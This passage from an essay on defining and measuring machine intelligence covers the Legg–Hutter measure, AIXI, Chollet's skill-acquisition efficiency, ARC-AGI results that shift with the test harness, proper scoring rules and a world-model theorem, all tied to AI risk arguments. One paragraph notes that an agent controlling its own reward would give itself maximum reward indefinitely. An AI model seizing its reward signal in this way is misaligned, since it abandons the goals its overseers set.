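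Leike and Hutter agree that these machines are unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory account of what makes a machine natural. Markus Müller tried to derive one from how easily machines can simulate each other, and found that the quantity he was looking for does not exist. Another idea is to allow only machines that need short interpreters to and from some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard. Some contrived machines also differ little from ordinary ones. If the prior has to keep AIXI to the prescribed behaviour whenever it expects more than a thousandth of the maximum reward, about ten extra bits are enough to make the contrived machine run ordinary programs.

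Dropping the weights does not help either. We could call one agent better than another only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But for any agent, some environment rewards exactly what it does and punishes a given rival, so Leike and Hutter proved that no agent is worse than another in this sense.

These results support the Riverside philosophers' view that reducing general intelligence to one quantity is arbitrary, at least if the quantity is supposed to cover every computable environment. Some comparisons still hold under any weighting. If the generalist in the toy case also ran the greenhouse perfectly, it would beat the specialist whatever the weights. Similarly, an AI system that matched or outdid people at every task relevant to gaining influence would score at least as well as they did on those tasks under any weighting, so changing the reference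 machine would offer little reassurance.

### No free lunch

A different objection is that no agent can be generally intelligent, because every method that does well on some problems must do badly on others. Bruce Edmonds based this objection on the "no free lunch" theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready. For example, if all eight sequences of three binary digits are equally likely, the next digit is as likely to be 0 as 1, whatever digits came before it. Every method of prediction therefore gets one and a half digits right on average.

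Legg and Hutter reply that the theorems assume equal weights for all problems, whereas their formula gives more weight to simple environments. This answers the mathematical objection, but anybody can escape the theorems by choosing unequal weights, so a reason to care about these particular weights has to come from facts about the world. The world is orderly. A heater that warmed the air yesterday will probably warm it tomorrow, and the same physics describes a greenhouse and a furnace. An agent that learns such regularities in one place can use them in another, and human success in the air and the deep sea is hard to explain otherwise.

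So the theorems give no good reason to think general ability is impossible in a world like this one. But the score still depends on the reference machine, even though the world is orderly. A dogmatic prior is also far from uniform, and it describes a world with a definite rule about vents, but that is not the kind of order our world has. Legg and Hutter also left open that a more general theorem might limit how high any computable agent can score, although they knew of no such result.

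### Where the formula puts the body

The agent in the formula is only a rule that connects incoming signals to outgoing ones, so the greenhouse program's thermometer, heater and vents belong to the environment, as would a robot's arms or a person's hands. Giving a system a new body means putting the same π in a different μ. The formula therefore assumes the separation of mind from body that Crawford rejects, and no theorem about π could count against Crawford's view.

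In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) treated rewards as coming from the environment, although human pain and pleasure arise inside the person. They thought the most accurate picture would have a separate goal system that interprets the state of the world and rewards the agent accordingly, but they made it part of the environment for simplicity. They could not put it under the agent's control, because a perfect agent would then give itself the maximum reward for ever, which they compared to people taking drugs.

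The boundary leaves out some things that happen to physical machines. If the greenhouse chip overheats and starts to miscalculate, the fault changes the program's behaviour without passing through its sensors. The rule π depends only on signals, so it cannot represent the fault. To include it, one would have to describe the chip as working correctly and the environment as garbling its commands.

AIXI considers only computable environments and is not computable itself, so none of the environments it considers can contain it. It therefore cannot model itself as part of the world or allow for another agent of its own kind. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) list this among the theory's shortcomings in *From AGI to ASI*, and point to a 2025 extension by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues in which agents can do both.

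### Approximations that run

In principle, a program can get as close to AIXI's score as one likes. Leike and Hutter describe a program that stores AIXI's actions for the opening steps in a table. The table covers enough steps that later rewards count for too little to matter. Such a program would be intelligent by Legg and Hutter's definition, which leaves out efficiency. But filling in the table would require knowing what AIXI would do.

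In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) built a version of the measure that runs on ordinary computers. They generated random programs in BF, a programming language with eight symbols, and added an instruction for producing random values. Each program served as an environment, which read the agent's actions and returned an observation and a reward. Longer programs turn up less often by chance, in the proportion the theory requires, so Legg and Veness could take a simple average of the results without calculating K. Because some programs might never stop, they discarded any that needed more than 1,000 steps in a single round. They also ran each environment with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

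They tested six agents, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs. In runs of 100,000 rounds, the agents ranked in the order they expected. The random agent scored lowest, followed by one that tracked the average reward from each action but ignored its observations. Next came three versions of Q-learning, a standard method that learns how valuable each action is in each situation. MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI, scored highest. It did relatively worse in shorter runs, apparently because its more complex model of the world took longer to learn. Letting it search more possible futures consistently raised its score.

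A sensible ranking of six simple agents is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about the reference machine. Legg and Veness changed details of the BF machine without much effect, and described their work as one data point in favour of simple, natural machines. They expected a machine resembling the programming language Lisp to favour environments built from lists, and one resembling Prolog to favour environments built from logical rules. For designers who wanted agents that could cope with real problems, the best complex machine would resemble the real world, weighting each challenge by how likely it was to occur. That would make the choice of machine much less arbitrary. The score would be less universal than its name suggests, but it would measure success in this world, which is what the argument about risk requires.

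One experiment shows why the choice of environments matters. Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues tested people and a simple Q-learning program in small artificial environments with three to nine states. Legg and Veness report that the people did no better than the program. They suspected that the random patterns in these environments suited algorithms better than humans. If so, doing well in abstract environments may have little to do with the abilities that let humans make steel and aircraft.

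### Universal AI as an endpoint

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper whose authors include Legg and Hutter, uses the score informally to place three levels of ability on one scale. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means roughly the ability of a median human on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means outperforming large groups of experts at virtually everything people do. Universal AI, defined by AIXI, is the top of the scale.

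Genewein and colleagues make the middle level more concrete. An ASI should reliably outdo tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, perhaps working ten times faster than they do. Genewein and colleagues limit the experts to 2010 technology so that they can't win by building an ASI and giving it the problem.

Genewein and colleagues do not calculate a score for any of these levels, and say they do not use the measure literally. They take from it the idea of a continuum with a known upper end, so human ability need not be a natural stopping point. That is reasonable, but a theoretical maximum far above humans does not show how close a practical machine can come to it. They acknowledge that the brute-force methods that approximate AIXI need rapidly growing amounts of computation for steady gains. They also expect real systems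 to progress unevenly across tasks, even though the ideal measure rises smoothly.

AIXI is a learning algorithm, so comparing it with a trained language model would be unfair unless AIXI had the same training data. Even then, a more specialised method might outperform it on any particular set of benchmarks. AIXI's advantage is certain only as the set of tasks grows towards all computable ones.

The report also applies the theory to present methods. A language model learns to predict text, and the better it predicts a text, the fewer bits are needed to store it, so good prediction amounts to good compression. Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a very large model on internet-scale data can be seen as a limited approximation of the universal predictor inside AIXI. Adding search and planning would supply the other half of AIXI. They conclude that the current approach might reach ASI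 without meeting a fundamental theoretical barrier, but they call the arguments "neither complete nor conclusive". They note that today's models still have trouble with continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning.

They also concede that the choice of reference machine may matter in practice, and tentatively suggest training on as much data as possible from "interesting sources". This would probably produce systems better suited to the actual world than any abstract machine could, but someone would still have to decide which sources are interesting.

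## Efficiency and generality

Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", so an optimisation process must be both efficient and able to work across domains to count as intelligent. Natural selection works across domains, since it has produced eyes, wings and venom, but it is extremely wasteful. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, but it could do nothing except play chess. Yudkowsky wanted a definition that would rank humans above both.

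### Natural selection and the graduate student

Natural selection can work on anything that genes affect, as long as the effect eventually changes how many offspring survive. It discovers what works by running millions of experiments on living organisms. Yudkowsky contrasts this with the biologist Cynthia Kenyon's remark that one graduate student can achieve in an hour what evolution could not in a billion years. The student can use general knowledge to rule out most of the possibilities without trying them. Similarly, a grower who wants to cool a greenhouse and knows that warm air rises will open the roof vents first and never test the hundreds of settings that leave them shut.

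Yudkowsky argues that producing the student does not make evolution the more intelligent of the two, because a maker can lack its product's abilities. Deep Blue's programmers, for example, could not have beaten Kasparov themselves. The argument works, but it raises the question of which resources to count when measuring efficiency. The student's hour of thought depended on a brain that took evolution an immense time to produce, and Deep Blue's moves depended on years of engineering. If that earlier work counts as a resource, both the student and Deep Blue look much less efficient.

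### What to divide by

Yudkowsky suggested dividing the bits of optimisation by the resources used. Hanson told him this made little sense, and an example in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* supports Hanson. In the example, one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing operations, and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations, but Yudkowsky thought the second was probably much better designed.

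A machine that made one random guess per operation would reach about 40 bits after a trillion guesses. Each doubling of the guesses would add only one bit, so reaching 80 bits would take more than a trillion trillion guesses. Random guessing could therefore explain the 40-bit mind's performance, but the 80-bit mind must be using a far better method.

Hanson preferred what economists call a production function, which gives a system's output for each combination of inputs. Yudkowsky doubted that this would help, because many of a mind's inputs and outputs have no common unit. The memories that go into an essay, for example, aren't interchangeable in the way computing time is. Market prices would supply a common unit, but they are only as good as the traders' judgement, and they can't be used to ask how intelligent the whole economy is. Observing a program's trade-offs doesn't establish a common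 unit either. If a program treats one unit of memory as equivalent to two processors, it may have balanced its resources well, or it may just be bad at using processors.

He admitted that "divide by total resources" was handwaving. He thought he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one system is more intelligent than another if it does better with the same resources. Many pairs of systems could not then be ranked. For example, one greenhouse program might learn its job from a week of readings but need a data centre, while another needs a year of readings but runs on a cheap chip. Ranking their efficiency would require deciding how much computing a given amount of data is worth.

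Legg and Hutter left computing resources out of their definition because they considered a resource limit "either superfluous, or wrong". If limits on computation are an unavoidable part of reality, every agent already faces them and the definition need not mention them. If the limits are avoidable, and someone discovers a vastly more powerful way to compute, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. Legg and Hutter add that a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a human would not strike us as more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

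The rat is a good example against division, although someone could still say that its brain was better designed. Legg and Hutter agree that efficiency is a key goal of AI research. They add that their measure favours one kind of efficiency, because an agent that learns quickly from its observations starts collecting rewards sooner.

Total ability and efficiency matter for different parts of the argument about risk. What a system can do today depends on its total ability, so a wasteful program in a large data centre may be more dangerous than an efficient one on a phone. Efficiency affects how much more the system could do with more resources and how many people could afford to run it. But a commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* pointed out that a mind that does well with one amount of computing power may not be able to use ten times as much.

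### Efficiency at learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, measured efficiency relative to information instead of computation. He argued that developers can give a system as much skill as they like by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data. For example, a greenhouse program could store the best vent setting for every combination of temperature and humidity. It would work perfectly for tomatoes but be useless if the grower switched to mushrooms.

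Chollet therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. In simplified form, his formula for one task is:

contribution to intelligence = skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

- Skill is the level of performance reached, weighted by how much we value it.
- Generalisation difficulty is the share of a good solution that can't be obtained from the system's starting state together with the simplest program that would have handled its training perfectly.
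- Priors are the share of the solution that the system contained before it started learning.
- Experience is the relevant new information that it received while learning, measured on the same scale.

The full definition averages this over possible courses of training and over a chosen range of tasks. Suppose two programs reach a skill of 1 on a task whose generalisation difficulty is 0.6 for both, and each starts with a tenth of the solution. One needs 0.3 of experience, so it scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3), or 1.5. The other needs 0.7, so it scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.7), or 0.75, half as much for the same final performance. Like Legg and Hutter's score, these quantities depend on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate them exactly.

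Under Chollet's definition, the intelligence behind Deep Blue's chess belongs to its programmers, who built in almost all of its skill, and the program is a product of that intelligence. Chollet acknowledged that computation, time, energy and risk might belong in the formula for some purposes, but he chose information because he thought it would do most to advance research.

Under Chollet's formula, however, a system that starts with a complete solution to a task faces no generalisation difficulty, so it gets no credit for that task no matter how well it performs. A machine that already contained a workable plan for gaining influence would get no credit for carrying it out, but the plan would work just as well. The measure is more relevant when the plan goes wrong and the machine has to learn something nobody prepared it for. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) expresses doubt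 that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning but treats such learning as one manifestation of it, which seems about right.

To test for this ability, Chollet created a set of puzzles now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. At the end of 2024, OpenAI's model o3 scored 87.5 per cent, which Chollet called a genuine breakthrough. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (Pfister and Jud, 2025) cites an estimated computing cost of about $346,000 and attributes the score to trying out huge numbers of combinations of known operations. This works on ARC-AGI-1 because a solver can check each candidate rule against the examples before answering, which isn't possible for most problems in the physical world.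 Even if Pfister and Jud are right about how o3 worked, the model needed only a few examples for each puzzle, so it looks efficient in its use of examples, though wasteful in its use of computation.

### The bee, the beaver and the tiger

The other condition is generality. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can do the other's job. In Yudkowsky's example, a human who has watched both can build a dam and strengthen it with a honeycomb structure. Deep Blue is similarly narrow, despite being better at chess than any human.

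Yudkowsky uses a tiger to show the limits of a narrow optimiser. A tiger is much harder to escape than a falling rock, because it changes course when its prey does and will wait under a tree if the prey climbs one. But it cannot defend itself against an armoured vehicle or poisoned meat, because these lie outside the domain in which it can plan. Similarly, Kasparov could have defeated Deep Blue by knocking the computer off the table. That would have taken far less skill than winning the game, and Deep Blue could not have foreseen or prevented it.

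These examples show that a broad ability can defeat a deeper but narrower one. The human has some help in them, though, since somebody had to make the vehicle or the poison, and Kasparov had arms. Yudkowsky accepts that a person thrown into a pit with the tiger, with no training or time to prepare, would be in trouble.

Human generality has limits too. Chollet compares it with physical fitness. Human bodies evolved for life on the African savanna, yet people can also swim across lakes and climb Everest. They would not survive for long on Venus, though. Chollet thinks the mind is similar. People find it hard to multiply ten-digit numbers or picture four dimensions. They are very good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point.

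Chollet concludes that generality is always relative to some range of tasks, and that AI researchers should use the human range as their reference. He rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to measure all intelligence on one absolute scale. His approach avoids having to weight every computable environment, but it is limited for assessing risk, because an AI system could be very good at something no human can do and a test built from human tasks would miss it.

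### Whether intelligence has one dimension

Kevin Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, objects to the idea that minds can be ranked by intelligence. He asks how one would rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no human could do, and a calculator is far better than people at arithmetic. Kelly infers that intelligence consists of many separate abilities and that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase.

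Kelly also argues from engineering that designers face trade-offs, so a machine that does everything will do each thing less well than a specialised machine. Machines as a group outperform people at running, lifting and cutting, but after two centuries of industry no single machine can do everything physical that an average person can. Like the Riverside philosophers, Kelly expects AI to produce unfamiliar minds with uneven abilities.

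The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), replies that a machine could exceed humans on every dimension that matters and so be smarter even by Kelly's standard. He then argues that a machine would not need to do this to have power over humans. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for sequences of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, humans are not smarter than chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees survive only because humans allow it.

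Russell's chimpanzee example convincingly answers the claim that superiority is meaningless or harmless because intelligence has many dimensions, but it doesn't show that a machine will get ahead on the dimensions that matter. Kelly's point about trade-offs is relevant here, though it is weaker for software than for physical machines. A crane can't also be a racing car, but a general program can use a calculator or a chess engine when it needs one. Trade-offs still apply when a fixed amount of computation has to be divided, but a company that wants a more general system can often buy more computation.

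Psychology offers some support for a single scale. People who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on others. Psychologists use factor analysis, a statistical method, to extract what the results have in common, which they call the *g* factor. But Chollet points out that physical tests would produce a similar factor. Good runners tend to be better than average at swimming and sit-ups, though fitness isn't a single thing inside the body. Intelligence tests also include only tasks that humans can do, so *g* provides little evidence about abilities outside that range.

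The same caution applies to combining AI benchmarks into a single index. If developers train each new model with more data and computation than the last, scores in law, programming and mathematics can rise together even if the three abilities have little in common. An index of these scores could still summarise progress well, and even predict a new model's results fairly well. But the correlation would depend on how developers happen to build models. A calculator, or a model trained for only one subject, would not fit the pattern.

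### A test without instructions

ARC-AGI-1 puzzles no longer separate leading models from people. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 per cent on them in July 2026, and 90.4 per cent on a harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Some of this progress may come from practice on ARC puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the benchmarks, noticed that Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's number codes for colours although nobody had given it the codes. The foundation thinks this strongly suggests that ARC data was well represented in the model's training.

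The foundation released a different kind of test in March 2026 and described it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of coloured cells and can take a few kinds of action, but receives no instructions or description of the goal. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers excluded words, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to make every game unlike existing video games.

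The score measures efficiency in actions. For each level, the foundation divides the human benchmark by the number of actions the AI system takes, then squares the result. If the benchmark is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 gets 25 per cent, and one that takes 100 gets 1 per cent. Internal reasoning doesn't count as an action, so a model can think for an hour before each move without lowering its score. The foundation treats actions as a single stand-in for data, time, computation and risk, and calls this choice "opinionated". Actions are a poor stand-in for computation, since a model can take fewer actions by computing more.

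The foundation says that humans can solve all the games, meaning that at least two out of ten people finished each one on their first attempt. But OpenAI later estimated that the average human tester would score 48 per cent on the public games. The best AI score at launch was 0.5 per cent.

A model needs software, called a harness, to show it each grid, keep a record of the game and send its moves. In one early experiment, researchers tested Claude Opus 4.6 with and without a harness built by people who had studied a few of the public games. On a version of one game, it scored zero without that harness and 97.1 per cent with it. On another game, it scored zero both times. The foundation concluded that such harnesses contain human knowledge about particular games and excluded them from its official results.

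A model's benchmark score can depend on the harness, the software that runs the model through the test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two features of the official harness that lowered the score of its model GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so each turn the model had to work out the game again from only its past moves and some brief notes. When the record grew too long, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, which summarises earlier material. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

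The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepted general settings of this kind as fair, provided that they were not developed for the benchmark and that every customer could use them. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons unequal. Another problem with the headline's comparison is that OpenAI's 38.3 per cent came from the public games, which are easier than the private ones used for the official scores, including Opus 5's 30.2 per cent.

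### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026, the foundation published two sets of results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same private games. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to write. Its Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. These are the results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, with the cost of each run to the nearest hundred dollars:

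| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The headline figures are Astra's best scores with each harness, 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the adapter, and they come from different levels of reasoning effort. At maximum effort the gap is about 36 points. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra did better in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness with the maximum. More reasoning at each move did not make up for losing the reasoning behind earlier moves. TNW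 also corrected a comparison, widely repeated and included in its own coverage, between Astra's 99.9 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7.

TNW's headline goes too far in the other direction. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two memory features in OpenAI's July experiment and still scored only 38.3 per cent on the easier public games, so Astra must have contributed a great deal itself. A score is best attributed to the model and its harness together. Likewise, a model that scores close to zero may lack the ability, or it may have the ability but no way to remember what it has learned.

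The Standard harness score is better for comparing models because every company's model is tested under the same conditions. For assessing risk, the adapter score is more useful because it is closer to what people could actually deploy: the adapter's features are general, and OpenAI already uses them in its products. An evaluator who tested only the Standard version would have underestimated Astra considerably, even though the adapter gave better results and was cheaper.

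With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions on 96 per cent of levels than the median person who finished the level. The foundation had expected efficiency in actions to keep separating humans from AI, but found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. The private set has 55 games, so the run cost about $315 per game, whereas the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Astra was therefore more efficient than people in actions but about 25 times less efficient in dollars, so the comparison again depends on the choice of denominator. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* sensibly plots score against cost instead of combining them.

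ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has reached AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%*, published on 28 October 2026, still gave the same two results.

### Uneven abilities

Near-perfect scores on one family of games are limited evidence of generality. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the objection that Chollet's approach may end up measuring aptitude for a particular class of puzzle. For example, Claude Opus 5's official score on ARC-AGI-3 was nearly four times the previous record, but its gain was much smaller on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. It scored 43.4 on Witness, statistically level with two other models. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor,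 Opus 4.8, in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles. Ning thinks the pattern fits such training but says his test can't identify what data Anthropic used. Either way, the model had learned something that transferred well to some new games and badly to others.

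Some of the apparent unevenness in a model's abilities comes from how it is tested. OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol could solve a longstanding open problem in mathematics, the cycle double cover conjecture, and still score 7.8 per cent on simple puzzle games. Much of this apparent gap in ability came from the harness. Kelly is right that a model can be much better at some tasks than others, but a low score doesn't always mean low ability. Anyone relying on an AI system being weak at some task would first need to check that it is still weak with better memory and tools.

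## From finding patterns to steering events

A program can recognise patterns without controlling anything. One that models exactly how a greenhouse warms and cools may still never adjust a vent. Using such a model to control events takes a loop of five steps.

1. Compress observations into a model. A year of hourly notes on whether the air grew warmer or cooler takes 8,760 bits to store as a plain list. If a rule about the sun gets each hour right 90 per cent of the time, the program can store the rule and about 4,100 bits of corrections instead.
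2. Predict what each action would cause. The air is at 25 degrees. The model predicts 27 in an hour if the vents stay shut, 23 if they open halfway and 21 if they open fully.
3. Compare the predictions with the goal, which is 21 degrees.
4. Act. The program opens the vents fully.
5. Update. Ten minutes later the air is no cooler. The program had given a 10 per cent chance that the vents were stuck. Stuck vents would produce this reading 95 per cent of the time and working vents 5 per cent, so the chance that they are stuck rises to 68 per cent. The program goes back to predicting, and running a fan now looks better.

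Predicting the effects of actions takes more than spotting regularities. Suppose the records show open vents on hot afternoons, because that is when the grower opened them. A program could correctly infer from an open vent that the air is probably hot. If it used the same correlation to choose actions, it would shut the vents to cool the greenhouse. It has to predict what will happen when it moves the vents itself. It might learn this by trying, by applying a general understanding of heat, or by reading about other people's attempts.

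### Rewarding honest probabilities

The loop works well only if the program's probabilities match how often things happen. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why it is easy to train a system to give bad probabilities. If developers reward the system with the number it assigned to the event that occurred, it will assign an enormous number to every event. If they then require the numbers to add up to 100 per cent, it will put all 100 on the most likely event.

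Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of sun. Claiming certainty scores one point 80 per cent of the time, or 0.8 on average. Reporting 80 per cent scores an average of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. (The supplement gives 0.64, which leaves out the 0.04 from cloudy days.) Exaggerating therefore raises the forecaster's average score under this linear rule. It no longer does so if the score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

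| Claimed chance of sun | Average linear score | Average logarithmic score (base 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.56 | −0.85 |
| 80% | 0.68 | −0.72 |
| 90% | 0.74 | −0.79 |
| 99% | 0.79 | −1.34 |
| 100% | 0.80 | minus infinity |

Slightly raising the claimed probability *q* improves the average logarithmic score through sunny days in proportion to 0.8/*q* and worsens it through cloudy days in proportion to 0.2/(1 − *q*). These effects are equal only when *q* is 0.8, so the honest report gives the best average score.

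Some other rules also reward honesty, including one that penalises the square of the error. The logarithm has the further advantage of giving the same total however someone divides up a question. If the forecaster gives cloud a probability of 0.5, and rain a probability of 0.4 if it is cloudy, the two logarithms add up to the logarithm of 0.2, the probability of cloud and rain together. Developers use the logarithmic rule to train language models to predict text.

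Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that there is roughly one good way to evaluate predictions. This is a little too strong when the forecasters are imperfect, because the squared-error and logarithmic rules can rank them differently. Suppose the sun shines on 99 days out of 100. One forecaster says every day that sun is certain, and another always gives it an 80 per cent chance. The first does better under the squared-error rule, with an average penalty of 0.01 against 0.046, but scores minus infinity under the logarithmic rule for the one cloudy day. A forecaster who reports the true probabilities still gets the best average score under both rules.

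### Shared facts and different goals

Systems that predict well tend to agree, at least if they start with the same information. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example of a webcam pointed at the sky, any method that predicts the next frame well will expect blue, grey or black. More data and computing power may therefore correct a prediction error without anyone working out what caused it.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the destination a free parameter of steering. Two opposing generals, for example, would not move any closer in their aims by becoming more skilled. Developers can't correct a system's destination just by making the system more capable, and Yudkowsky and Soares know of no simple score that measures whether it is aiming where people want.

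Two good predictors can give the same forecasts for everything observed so far and still give different ones for the effects of an untried action. This matters for steering because plans often depend on such actions. For example, two programs given years of data from a greenhouse with its vents shut may make identical, excellent forecasts but predict different results from opening a vent. Opening one would show which prediction is better, but until then their forecasts score equally well.

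To support the division between beliefs and goals, Yudkowsky and Soares cite a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The theorem concerns choices between gambles and has four conditions:

- The agent can compare any two gambles.
- Its preferences never run in a circle.
- No outcome is so good or bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else.
- Mixing the same third gamble into two others doesn't reverse its choice between them.

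An agent that meets these conditions chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. The conditions do not restrict which outcomes have high utility. Violating them can leave an agent worse off. For example, a grower who prefers tomatoes to peppers, peppers to mushrooms and mushrooms to tomatoes might pay a small fee for each exchange and end up with the original crop and less money.

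The supplement gives the example of Aesop's fox, who fails to reach some grapes and decides they were probably sour. If a rabbit then offers to fetch them for a trifle and the fox refuses, he has either wasted energy jumping or missed a cheap meal. He let his failure to get the grapes change his prediction of how they would taste.

The theorem doesn't support everything the supplement uses it for. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities of the gambles as given, so their result yields a utility function but no beliefs. Leonard Savage later derived both from an agent's preferences. But *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that we can fit beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts at random and has learned nothing about the world. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem also allows any goal without making any particular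 goal likely, so we would have to study training to learn how often it produces dangerous goals.

Yudkowsky and Soares deny that the distinction between predicting and steering offers a safe way to build a superintelligence that only predicts. They argue that predicting the physical world may require designing an experiment and changing the plan partway through, for example because the magnets are too weak. They also count choosing what to think about next as a kind of steering. They are right that prediction and steering can't be fully separated. But choosing the next calculation is steering within very narrow bounds, and a further argument is needed to show that a system good at it would also try to change the outside world.

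### Recovering a model from behaviour

The loop starts with a model, but a system might be able to steer without one. The roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so that machines could act intelligently by responding to what they sense, with no internal representation of their surroundings. Richens and colleagues proved that a sufficiently general agent can't avoid learning a model, provided that certain assumptions hold:

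- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two possible actions. Its probabilities never change, and every state can be reached from every other.
- The agent observes the whole state, and its history and goal fully determine its next action.
- Its goals are sequences of up to *n* sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. A maintenance robot, for example, might either repair a machine step by step or go and alert an engineer.
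- For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

A world model here means an estimate, for each state and action, of how likely each next state is. The proof shows how to extract these estimates from the agent's choices. Suppose a greenhouse button opens a sticky vent 70 per cent of the time, and an observer wants to learn that figure only by watching the program. The observer lets the program choose whether to aim for the vent to open at most *r* times or more than *r* times in the next 100 presses, and the program's first move reveals its choice. A competent program chooses "more than" when *r* is 10 and "at most" when *r* is 95. A perfect program switches at about 70, so the switch reveals the probability. Repeating this for every state, action and result produces the whole model.

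An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but the theorem limits the resulting error:

error ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

*P* is the true probability and *n* is the number of sub-goals. If *P* is 0.7, *n* is 101 and the agent succeeds at least 90 per cent as often as the best possible one, the estimate is off by at most about 7 percentage points. With 10,001 sub-goals, the maximum error falls to 0.7 points. Even an agent that succeeds half as often as the best gives an estimate within about 9 points at *n* = 101. An agent therefore needs accurate knowledge to be competent over long sequences of sub-goals.

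The knowledge can still have gaps. For an event with a one-in-a-thousand chance, the 101-step agent's estimate could be off by nearly five times that probability. An agent could do well at most goals while being badly wrong about rare accidents. An agent that cares only about the next state needs no model at all. It has to know which button is most likely to open the vent, but not how likely, and Richens and colleagues proved that nothing useful about the probabilities can be inferred from its choices.

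Richens and colleagues tested the method on an agent in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. At every level of training, the agent failed completely at some goals, so the assumption about competence didn't hold. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agent learned to handle longer goals. This is encouraging, but the environment was tiny and the agent could see all of it. They say it isn't clear what an agent would have to learn about things it can't observe.

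In their title, "contain" means only that someone could work out the model from the agent's choices. An impossibly large table listing a good action for every goal and history would contain a model in this sense, even if no part of it ever made a prediction, so the theorem doesn't establish that the agent plans by consulting a model. It does improve on an older result, the good regulator theorem of Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, which people often cite as proof that anything that controls a system must model it. Richens and colleagues object that the older theorem shows only that the best controller acts deterministically, a condition that a device doing the same thing in every state would meet.

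A system can have a good model and still be bad at reaching goals. Someone who has just learned the rules of chess knows exactly what every move does to the board but will lose to almost any experienced player. A weather service can forecast a frost but can't prevent it. Richens and colleagues note that an accurate model is enough, in principle, to work out good actions for any well-defined goal without further data. In practice, the system also needs enough skill and computation to plan, and a way to act.

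### How much control information provides

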